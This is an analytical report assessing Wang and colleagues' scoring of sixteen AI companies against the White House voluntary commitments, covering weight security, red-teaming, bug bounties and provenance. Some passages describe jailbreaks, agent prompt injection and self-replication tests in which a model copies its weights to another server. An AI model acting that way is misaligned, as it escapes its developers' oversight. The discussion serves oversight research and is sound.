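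That signatory is Inflection, and its score suggests that signing early did little by itself to raise a company's score. With 11 points, it is below the September group's average of about 13. But one company is weak evidence, particularly as four of the seven points that Inflection earned without defaults depend entirely on documents from 2023. It may have stopped publishing much about safety. About half of its zeros were for claims that the scorers found but judged insufficient. For example, the company said it had commissioned outside experts to test its models but gave no details.

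Wang and colleagues say the first group may have done better because it had more time, but they note that both groups had at least fifteen months. They suggest instead that the July companies' business practices fit the commitments better. That seems right, since the two rounds were less than eight weeks apart, which is little time to earn another seven points.

It also fits what is known about how the groups formed. The White House went first to the companies building the most powerful models, and four of those companies then founded the Forum in the same month. Being a leading developer would explain the early signature, the Forum membership and the high score, without any of the three causing another.

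Membership might still help. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues note that the Forum has published technical reports meant partly to help companies fulfil voluntary commitments. But the reports they cite are dated 2025, and the scores stop at the end of 2024, so those reports can't explain the difference. The Forum's four founders average 78%, against 67% for Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months later. You would expect this gap if membership improved conduct over time, but equally if the founders were already the companies most occupied with the subject.

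Money alone doesn't explain the scores well either. Apple and Nvidia are among the most valuable companies in the world, but they scored 13% and 50%, while Anthropic, which is much smaller than either, scored 80%. Apple's low score also affects the Forum comparison. The ten non-members average 40.7% with Apple and 43.7% without it.

### Totals that differ between versions

Six companies' totals differ between versions of the paper, or between the text and the figure of the same version. Wang and colleagues released the full paper in August 2025 and revised it in September. A shorter version appeared in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS also lists the paper. The September and AIES texts give the same company totals, so they share a column here.

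| Company | August text | August figure | September and AIES text | September figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 83.3% | 80% | 80.0% | 80% |
| Microsoft | 83.3% | 73% | 73.3% | 73% |
| Google | 80.0% | 77% | 76.7% | 77% |
| Salesforce | Not listed | 47% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Palantir | 36.7% | 37% | 36.7% | 47% |
| Scale AI | 36.7% | 37% | 36.7% | 40% |

The August text had Anthropic and Microsoft tied with OpenAI for first place, which appears to be a mistake. Wang and colleagues already gave the Forum members' average as 74.4% in that version, which matches the totals in the August figure, while the totals in the text would average 77.2%. The revised text corrected all three companies' totals and added Salesforce, which the August list had left out.

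The changes to Salesforce, Palantir and Scale AI differ because the scores themselves rose between August and September. The August scores add up to 251 points and the September scores to 256. Three of the five new points are Palantir's default points for weight security. Those three points are also why the average for that commitment is 17% in some places and 23% in others.

Salesforce and Scale AI each got one of the other two points, apparently for sharing information with other companies. In August, seven signatories (44%) had that point. In the AIES version, nine (56%) did.

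The September and AIES texts give averages updated after these changes but still list Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7%. Those scores are inconsistent with the stated average of 53.3%, because the sixteen totals in the text average only 52.5%. The totals in the September figure average exactly 53.3% and also reproduce the published median, standard deviation and group averages, so the main table above uses the figure's scores of 47% for Palantir and 40% for Scale AI.

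The scores in the figure add up to 256 points, but those in the company tables at the back of the full paper add up to 255, so at least one indicator must differ between them. The difference of one point out of 480 has no visible effect on the average.

The headline average has also varied. Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract on the NeurIPS site, which fits the August scores. The AIES abstract has 54%, but the body of that paper has 53.3%. An average of 54% would require a total of about 259 points, more than either set of scores contains.

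The revisions also moved the group averages slightly, because all five new points went to September signatories outside the Forum. The non-members' average rose from 39.0% to 40.7%, and the September group's from 42.5% to 44.6%. Palantir rose from 37% to 47%, entirely through default points, which was the biggest change to any company's actual scores between the two versions.

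## Securing model weights, the lowest-scoring commitment

The signatories scored lower on protecting model weights than on any other commitment. Only five of the sixteen companies earned any of the three available points from published evidence, and none earned all three. A thief could do a lot of damage by running a stolen model without the developer's safeguards. Governments have repeatedly addressed weight security. Wang and colleagues cite the G7's code of conduct, guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and a 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure.

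### What the scorers accepted

The commitment has three indicators, each with a narrow test:

1. A company must keep its weights in a secure environment. It has to describe controls that protect the weights themselves, so general good practice in cloud security or cybersecurity earns nothing.
2. A company must run a programme to detect insider threats. The programme can cover either its models or its AI services.
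3. A company must limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it. Limits on access to data or code don't count.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat detection | Limited access | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Palantir | Default | Default | Default | 3 |
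| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No | 0 each |

A company needed little evidence to earn the insider threat point. Anthropic earned it because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, "indicates the existence of an insider risk program". The scorers did not ask how the programme worked. The White House had asked for a "robust" programme, comparable to the protection for a company's most valuable trade secrets, but the criteria test neither requirement.

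Anthropic's policy also discussed tools for managing access, but the scorers gave no point for them because the company had not tied them specifically to weights. This requirement did not apply to insider programmes, which could earn their point by covering AI services in general.

Cohere failed for the same reason. It limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to "authorized employees who require it for their role", which is close to the White House's wording. The scorers objected that restricting access to cloud infrastructure is not the same as restricting access to weights. The limit presumably covers the weights if Cohere keeps them in that cloud, but Cohere had not said so. Cohere also cited SOC 2, a common audit standard for companies that handle customers' data, which the scorers rejected as too general.

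Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. Meta scored zero on access, but the scorers' explanation repeats the sentence about insider threats word for word, so it is unclear what Meta had published about access.

The scorers seem to have been easier on Google. They gave it the point for access because it limits access to "necessary personnel" for business purposes, and they cited a page titled *How Google protects its production services*. Neither the title nor their explanation mentions weights or Gemini, so it's hard to see why Google got the point when Cohere didn't.

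Microsoft earned its two points for a document it prepared for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, about a year before it released its flagship model, Phi-4. IBM sold relevant security services to clients but got three zeros because it didn't clearly disclose that it used the same practices in training its Granite models. Nvidia lost two points for much the same reason.

The scorers gave 37 zeros for this commitment. In about 14 cases they found something related but judged it insufficient, and in the other 23 they found nothing relevant.

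### Two averages, 17% and 23%

Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in the abstract of the conference version and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from three points that Palantir received by default. The five companies with published evidence earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17%, and Palantir's points bring the total to 11, or 22.9%.

According to the paper's text, eleven companies, including Palantir, scored zero and none received full marks. But the tables give Palantir 100%, which leaves ten companies at zero. The default points were added when the paper was revised, and some sentences seem not to have been updated. Only the 23% figure matches the published company totals.

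Neither average describes very well how companies with weights to protect performed. Without Palantir, the total is 8 points out of 45, or 18%. Weight security ranks last by any of these figures, since the next lowest commitment, on bug bounties, averages 34%.

### Companies with little to protect

Palantir received default points because it apparently develops no frontier models. Scale AI received three zeros, although its flagship, Donovan, is a planning tool. The scorers may have thought Scale AI builds enough models for the commitment to apply, but they don't explain why they treated the two companies differently. Treating Scale AI like Palantir would have raised the average to 29%.

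Open weights are a more common complication. The White House limited this commitment to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so it doesn't cover weights that anyone can download. Seven signatories had published the weights of their flagship models by early 2025: Cohere, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI.

Companies that publish their model weights still have to protect each model until its release. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so it presumably held unreleased weights in December 2024, when the scorers stopped counting evidence. A company whose weights were stolen at that stage might lose only a few months' lead over its rivals. The theft would matter far more if tests before release showed that the model was too dangerous to publish, because the thief would already have it.

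Poor fit explains little of the low average, though. Excluding Palantir and the seven companies with open weights leaves eight signatories: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Inflection, OpenAI and Scale AI. They earned 6 of their 24 available points, or 25%, compared with the published average of 23%. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned four of those six points.

### Secrecy as an explanation

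A company might stay silent about its security to avoid helping thieves, but Wang and colleagues argue that most could say more, since at least one company met each of the three indicators.

That reply doesn't quite work for any single company. Anthropic had not shown that it limited access to its weights, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had shown that it looked for insider threats. Perhaps each company was willing to reveal two facts but thought that revealing all three would give an attacker too much information.

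This seems unlikely, given how little the indicators require. A competent thief would already assume that a leading AI developer restricts access to its weights and watches for suspicious behaviour. It would be more useful to the thief to know which employees have access, what sets off an alert and which weaknesses the company has not fixed, but a company can earn all three points without publishing any of that. OpenAI even named AccessManager, the internal service it uses to control access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic's missing point also looks like a matter of wording, and one more sentence in its policy would probably have earned it.

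A bigger weakness in this reply is that companies that disclosed no measures may have had none. A company with no insider threat programme, for example, can't earn the point by being more open.

Some companies mentioned securing model weights but gave outsiders nothing to check. Wang and colleagues quote one company's statement that it was "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", which has too little detail to be useful to a thief or anyone else.

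### How secure the weights are

The scores also don't measure how strong a company's protection is. The White House asked for an "appropriately secure environment" but did not name the attackers it should keep out, and what a company has to build depends heavily on who those attackers are.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, proposed a way to be more specific, with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers a developer could withstand. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the team identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one.

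A developer at SL1 can defend itself against amateurs. At SL3 it can defend itself against more advanced threats, such as organised cybercriminals and insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes the top level, SL5, as protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. A company at any of the five levels could earn all three points for the commitment by publishing the required statements.

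In *Security*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website about protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker added that none of this was "publicly stated anywhere".

If that estimate is roughly right, the scores can understate or overstate a company's security. A frontier developer at SL2 or SL3 would already have the kinds of controls the indicators cover, so zeros such as Google's for a secure environment probably reflect missing documents more than weak security. But a company with a good score could still be an easy target for a determined government. The estimate covers only frontier developers, so it doesn't help in judging Adobe or Salesforce.

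No company seems close to reaching SL5. Thiergart and colleagues released the first revision of their SL5 standard only in May 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, which would make little sense if the leading companies had already reached it.

The techniques and know-how behind a model are also worth stealing. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), published in July, identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain it. The paper says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed at the lower security levels, which suggests that outsiders don't know whether they are. The White House commitment does not mention this kind of theft.

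### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic has published a good deal about weight security since the cut-off. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards than its earlier models had. Anthropic reported that these safeguards included measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers, and admitted that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". It adopted the stricter tier as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it.

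*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) described one of the measures, a restriction on network traffic leaving Anthropic's systems. Weights are very large files, so limiting outbound traffic makes stealing them slower and easier to notice. This disclosure is much more informative than those that earned points in 2024, and it doesn't obviously help an attacker.

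More detail also gave critics more to dispute. Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against criminals, corporate spies, its own employees and state hackers running broad campaigns, but not against "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company was falling short of this standard. The dispute was partly about who counts as a sophisticated insider, since the promise doesn't cover them. The post is an outsider's reading of the policy, not an audit, but Meta's statement of intent had too little detail for a dispute like this.

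Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights as valuable targets for attackers that include "well-resourced state actors", a group the ASL-3 standard does not cover. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and added public roadmaps with goals for security and other areas. It describes those goals as "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its own progress on them in public.

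Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, would probably earn the company the point it missed in 2024. Anthropic states there that it protects its models with two-party controls, which normally means that no one can get access alone, and that it explicitly validates each user's access. It also hires independent assessors to test its security and makes the resulting documents available through its Trust Center.

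The same page now has less about insiders. An archived version used the heading "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". The July 2026 heading is "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and none of the eight items under it mentions insiders. A scorer who read only this page might give Anthropic the point for access but not the one for insiders. Anthropic's practices probably haven't changed, but its score could change because the page was edited.

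### Disclosure under California law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires some developers to publish the sort of information the scorers were looking for. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". The National Law Review reports that they must also review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of any material change.

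State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and his office described it in a press release as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments. The bill also fills the biggest gap in the commitments on weight security, because the White House asked companies to protect their weights but did not ask them to publish anything about how they did it.

The law covers only a few signatories. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers about five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance plans, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects model weights.

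Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic way to verify them. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. A company that broke its promise to protect its weights might therefore be caught only after someone stole them.

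Some companies that the law doesn't cover may also have published relevant policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Such policies usually cover information security. Eight of the twelve companies are signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero on securing model weights in 2024.

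### Which zeros would change

The table gives the likely effect of rescoring the companies under the same criteria with evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Company | Zeros in 2024 | Likely effect of a rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limited access | Probably becomes a yes, based on its July 2026 page |
| Google | Secure environment; insider threats | The first probably changes if its framework meets California's requirements; the second might |
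| Meta | All three | A secure environment probably changes for the same reason; the other two need evidence that its plans are now in place |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | Insider threats | Might change, depending on how they describe protection against internal parties |
| Amazon | Insider threats; limited access | Might change, depending on how specific its safety policy is |
| Cohere, Nvidia | All three | Might change, for the same reason |
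| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | All three | Less reason to expect a change, since none is on METR's list |

The score for insider threats is the hardest of the three to predict. A company could satisfy California's requirement on internal parties by describing who has access to its weights, without running any programme to detect misuse by those people. Safety policies also tend to describe what a company will do once its models become more dangerous, and the scorers gave no points for such plans.

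Changing only Anthropic's zero would raise the average from 23% to 25%. If the five companies that Brookings names all earned full marks, the average would reach 40%, above the 2024 averages for bug bounties and red-teaming. Full marks for all eight signatories on METR's list would raise it to 56%. Any further increase would require new evidence from companies such as Adobe, Apple and IBM.

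## Red-teaming and bug bounties

Red-teaming and bug bounties are ways of finding a model's faults before someone exploits them. The signatories averaged 35% on red-teaming and 34% on bounties. The table shows which points Wang and colleagues gave each company.

| Company | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | All listed risks | New bounty | AI in existing bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
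| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adobe | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Apple, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce | No | No | No | No | No |

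### Red-teaming by a company's own staff

Seven companies earned the point for internal red-teaming. To earn it, a company had to distinguish its staff's work from that of outsiders and show that its staff tested for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security.

Six companies scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators, though five of them had reported some internal red-teaming. Adobe tested its image generator, Firefly. Apple used both manual and automated attacks, IBM recruited volunteers from its workforce, and Inflection had a safety team that tested its models. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises. These five received zeros because their reports were too vague for the scorers to tell whether the tests covered the required risks. The scorers found no evidence of red-teaming at the sixth company, Palantir.

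The scorers don't seem to have applied this requirement to every company. They justify Amazon's point by saying that its staff red-team its AI systems by hand, and Microsoft's by saying that it has a team that looks for safety and security vulnerabilities in its latest models. Neither reason mentions national security. The companies' documents may well cover it, but as written these reasons are hardly stronger than Salesforce's 19 exercises.

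The point also doesn't depend on how thorough the testing was. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This couldn't affect OpenAI's score, because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and assessed a later model, o1.

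### Self-replication and tool use

Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for red-teaming for every risk that the White House listed. A company that omitted even one risk got a zero on this criterion. Companies most often left out self-replication and tool use.

A test for self-replication checks whether a model could copy itself to another computer and keep running there. A tester might give the model access to a server and see how many of the necessary steps it can complete, such as finding its own weights, renting a second machine and starting the copy. Tests of tool use measure what a model can do once a developer connects it to other software or physical equipment, which could execute a harmful command that would otherwise only be text in a chat window.

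Google's reports left out tool use. The scorers found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested for either risk. Nvidia described the risks it tested for only in general terms and said too little about weapons and hacking.

Microsoft lost the point for self-replication because the scorers found that PyRIT, its software framework for red-teaming generative AI, did not cover that risk. This is rather odd evidence, since the risks a tool covers don't show what Microsoft tested on Phi-4, its flagship model. Microsoft could have run other tests without PyRIT, or skipped some of PyRIT's tests.

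Meta's zero has better support because a journalist asked the company. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that Meta did not test for it specifically. The spokesperson said Meta did assess its models' ability to carry out cyber operations autonomously, which could be considered a precursor. Meta's zero is therefore one of the few in the study that reflect what a company did as well as what it published.

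Anthropic's pass is harder to justify. The scorers passed it because it described red-teaming for national security, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for trust and safety. That description doesn't mention self-replication or tool use, and other companies lost the point for those omissions. Under a different indicator, the scorers note that Anthropic published evaluation results on autonomous replication for Claude 3.5. Those results might cover self-replication, but the scorers refused to count IBM's safety evaluations as red-teaming, and tool use would still be unexplained. For OpenAI, by contrast, they cite only the o1 system card and state that its external red-teaming covered every listed risk.

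Anthropic may have tested for everything on the list, but the published reason for giving it this point doesn't meet the standard the scorers applied to Google. Without the point, Anthropic would have 23 points, level with Google.

The requirement to cover every risk is also stricter than the September 2023 wording, which was limited to the risks relevant to a model. Adobe, for example, couldn't earn the point without testing whether its image generator can copy itself to another server. The scorers gave companies with text models default points on watermarking but made no similar allowance here.

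### The Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge

Eight companies earned the point for external red-teaming. The criteria require a structured exercise devoted to testing by outsiders, rather than a bug bounty, and a public description of what the outsiders did.

Four of the eight, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, earned the point only because they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at which visitors tried to make language models misbehave. Anthropic, Google and Meta took part too, but the scorers also found that they had worked with outside experts. OpenAI earned its point for setting up a network of experts to help assess risks.

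Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 page from one of the organisers, Humane Intelligence, but don't give the event's date. The event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The four companies signed the commitments about a month later, on 12 September.

The event also came before most of the models the study scored. Cohere's Command R+, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out in 2024, so nobody at the convention could have tested them. Scale AI supplied the platform on which visitors attacked other companies' models, but that isn't evidence that anyone outside Scale AI red-teamed its own flagship, Donovan.

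Taking part in the challenge shows that a company was willing to support public testing once in 2023, which is to its credit. But it is almost no evidence of whether the company kept its promise, because the company had not yet made that promise or released the models it covers.

Some of the companies that scored zero may have come closer than their scores suggest. IBM had an outside firm red-team its flagship model, Granite, but gave too few details of how the work was done. Salesforce had run two external exercises, but the scorers couldn't tell how organised they were. Google passed partly because independent groups did what it called "unstructured" red-teaming, although the criteria require a structured exercise.

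Without the four points that depend on the challenge, the red-teaming average would fall from 35% to 27%. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI would have no red-teaming points, raising the number of companies at zero from six to nine.

### Which companies pay for reports

Four companies earned the point for a new bug bounty and seven for adding AI systems to an existing one. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points, so eight of the 16 companies earned at least one.

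Several of the eight companies with neither ran programmes that nearly qualified. Apple had extended its bounty to the servers that handle AI requests, but not to the AI systems. Salesforce cited its bounty as evidence that it had kept this commitment, but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. Palantir's bounties did not mention AI. Scale AI had offered prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI models, but the scorers reasonably decided that writing exam questions is not the same as reporting unsafe behaviour. They found nothing relevant for IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI.

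Nvidia's zero is a misleading measure of how it treated people who found flaws. In *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?*, Adam Jones (2024) reviewed companies' reporting procedures in February 2024 and sent test reports to see whether the procedures worked. Nvidia and Google both got perfect scores, and Jones singled out Nvidia's contact point for model vulnerabilities as exceptionally clear and easy to use.

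The two results are compatible because Jones also drew on companies' commitments to the British government, which asked for a working way to report flaws, while the White House asked for rewards. Nvidia had a good reporting channel but no known bounty. A reply from the company may matter more than a payment to someone who has just found a dangerous fault.

Most companies did badly on Jones's test. A company that just listed an email address and answered its messages would have ranked in the top five. Companies handled reports of ordinary security flaws better than reports about their models. Jones found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies were able to publish a working address.

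A company can also earn the point with a bounty that excludes the faults that matter most for AI safety. Google, Microsoft and Meta each received it for an existing bounty, but according to Transformer, their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's invitation-only programme paid specifically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

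### The dispute over OpenAI's bounty

Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies' safety work for the project AI Lab Watch, criticised OpenAI's bounty in 2024. In its account of his criticisms, Transformer reported that the bounty excluded problems with OpenAI's models, even though the commitment covered them.

The scorers give OpenAI two points for its bug bounty, and their only source is OpenAI (2023), *Announcing OpenAI's Bug Bounty Program*, dated 11 April 2023, three months before the company signed the commitments. One point is for launching a bounty for its systems, and the other is for expanding the bounty "to include model issues". The second point seems unsupported, because the source announces a new programme, not an expansion.

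The programme's rules contradict the second reason. At the launch, TechTarget quoted the rules as saying that issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a service. A July 2024 copy of OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the bounty, still stated that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program". That passage is headed "Model Issues", which may be where the scorers got their phrase, though they don't cite the rules.

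OpenAI argued that safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs". The argument has some merit. A company can fix an exposed password once and check that the fix worked. But if a model sometimes gives instructions for making a weapon, retraining may stop it from answering one version of the question while it still answers many others. It is also hard to tell whether two people who used different prompts have found the same fault, and so whether both should be paid.

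Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes that people who report a harmful output fill in a standard form, including a measure of how often the output appears for relevant prompts. A company could then reproduce the problem and judge how serious it was. This would not make the fault easier to fix, but a company can pay a bounty for a useful report before anyone has a complete fix.

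In July 2023, OpenAI signed commitments that give "unsafe behaviors" as the example of weaknesses companies should pay people to disclose, and it published the text in *Moving AI governance forward*. A year later, its bug bounty rules still excluded reports of such behaviors.

OpenAI's best defence is that the White House also allowed companies to add AI systems to an existing bounty. ChatGPT is an AI system, and OpenAI's bounty already paid for security flaws in it. Stein-Perlman himself told Transformer that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies", because the commitment's wording is so vague.

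OpenAI can fairly argue that it kept the promise, but its score is harder to defend. The criteria for a new bounty require rewards for model vulnerabilities and safety issues, which OpenAI's rules excluded. The point for an existing bounty is easier to defend if covering security flaws in ChatGPT is enough, but the reason the scorers gave for it appears to be false.

If OpenAI lost one of the two points, it would have 24 and tie with Anthropic for first place. If it lost both, it would have 23, tied with Google and behind Anthropic. If Anthropic also lost its doubtful point for covering the listed risks, all three companies would have 23.

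More detailed categories would have avoided part of this problem. In *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, Piao (2026) studied a list of 264 AI vendors and distinguished policies that welcome reports of AI vulnerabilities, policies that don't mention them, and policies that exclude them or offer no way to report them. Salesforce's silence and OpenAI's explicit exclusion of model safety issues would fall into different categories, and neither would count as welcoming reports. Vendors beyond the signatories also differ significantly in whether and how they acknowledge flaws specific to AI, as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes.

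### Legal protection for outside researchers

Someone who tests a model without permission may break the developer's terms of use. Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules. The White House did not ask for it, and none of the thirty indicators covers it. According to Jones, the British government did ask for it in its guidance on reporting security flaws.

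Wang and colleagues connect the low bounty scores with *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. It found that companies' bounty policies and protections for outside research were unclear and uneven, and argued that fear of legal reprisal discouraged people from reporting flaws. This supports the rubric study's concern but is not a fully independent check, since Klyman and Bommasani worked on both papers.

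Some protection for researchers existed by the end of 2024. Microsoft's safe harbour policy covered the bounty for its Copilot assistant. OpenAI's 2024 rules denied safe harbour to anyone who used threats or extortion, which implies that researchers who followed the rules had it. Cohere allowed intentional stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API, the interface developers use to access its models. Such permission may help independent testing more than a small reward would, but Cohere scored zero on bounties.

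Safe harbour usually covers only research within a programme's scope. Gleave points out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. Companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so researchers who look for them can't be sure they are protected.

Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he says his experience has been uneven, and that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act at all. An unknown researcher without such contacts would presumably find it harder.

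### OpenAI's terms in 2026

OpenAI now pays for some reports that its original rules excluded. In March 2026, it announced a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). The new bounty runs alongside the older security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or roughly twelve a month.

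The new programme focuses on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. It covers third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and data theft through an agent. SecurityWeek reports that it also covers ways around OpenAI's protections against abuse, and that it follows the security bounty's rules with some additions. Researchers who stay within its scope probably therefore have the same safe harbour as before.

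This programme still excludes jailbreaks. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as excluding ways around its content policies that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to use rude language. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It therefore maintains a narrower version of its 2023 objection that model problems are not discrete bugs.

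For some severe risks, OpenAI runs private bounties that researchers can apply to join. Earlier bounties covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biological bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). To win, a researcher must defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI defined in advance, though the company may give smaller awards for partial success. The fixed challenge addresses much of the company's old objection because it gives both sides a clear test of whether a jailbreak worked.

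These programmes would give OpenAI a much stronger claim to the point for a new bounty than the 2023 announcement did, but the public programme came fifteen months after the scorers' cut-off.

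## High scores and vague commitments: watermarking, reporting, information sharing and public benefit

The signatories' average scores on the other five commitments range from 92% for content provenance, the highest of all eight, to 35% for work on society's greatest challenges, the same as for red-teaming. The table shows how many of the sixteen companies earned each point, counted from the scores Wang and colleagues published.

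| Commitment | Average | Companies that earned each point |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | 92% | Marking images and video 15; detection tool 15; common standards 15; marking audio 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | Capabilities 16; inappropriate uses 15; limitations 12; appropriate uses 12; societal risks 7; safety evaluations 5; results of adversarial testing 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research 12; child protection 11; privacy 10; trust and safety teams 2 |
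| Information sharing | 53% | Membership of a forum 16; sharing with companies 9; a forum that shares information on risks 7; sharing with government 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Research and development 9; training for students and workers 8; public understanding 0 |

Nearly all the companies earned the points for easy steps, such as describing a product, listing its prohibited uses or joining a consortium. Only a few earned the points for publishing test results or giving the government access to their models.

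### Content provenance

Half the companies got all four provenance points by default, because their flagship models make neither images nor audio. The other eight average 83.9%, which is higher than the average for any other commitment. That figure equals 26 points out of 31, so it appears to leave out Amazon's default point for audio. Apple scored zero, which explains four of the five missing points. Stability AI lost the fifth because the scorers found no evidence that it marked audio.

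Companies mark AI-generated media in two main ways. The first is to attach a record to the file stating where it came from. The best-known system for this, Content Credentials, follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes six of the eight companies. The second is to add a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which changes the image or sound too slightly for people to notice but enough for software to detect.

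A company passed if it had developed one of these systems and put it to use. The White House asked for "robust" mechanisms, and the word appears in the names of two indicators, but the criteria included no test of whether the marks last. A record attached to a file disappears when someone takes a screenshot, and many websites strip such records from uploads. A watermark usually survives a screenshot, but heavy editing can damage it.

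A company can also earn a watermarking point by marking the output of only one product, because the criteria require marking for content from "any" of its public models. Microsoft earned its audio point by watermarking speech from a single feature, which imitates a particular person's voice. In the White House text, "any" reads more naturally as "every", at least for in-scope systems introduced after a company has built its watermark.

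Some of the evidence has little to do with marking AI output. Adobe got its audio point for a web app that lets creators sign their own work, including sound files. A musician can use it to claim credit for a recording, but signing is optional and the app does not mark synthetic speech. Adobe's total is probably right anyway, because its flagship model makes only images and Amazon got a default point for audio on the same grounds.

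The point for a detection tool was just as easy to earn. OpenAI got it for a tool that estimates how likely it is that DALL-E 3 made an image. The scorers did not ask how often the tool was wrong or whether the public could use it. Stability AI's adoption of Content Credentials was the only evidence behind both its detection point and its point for marking images.

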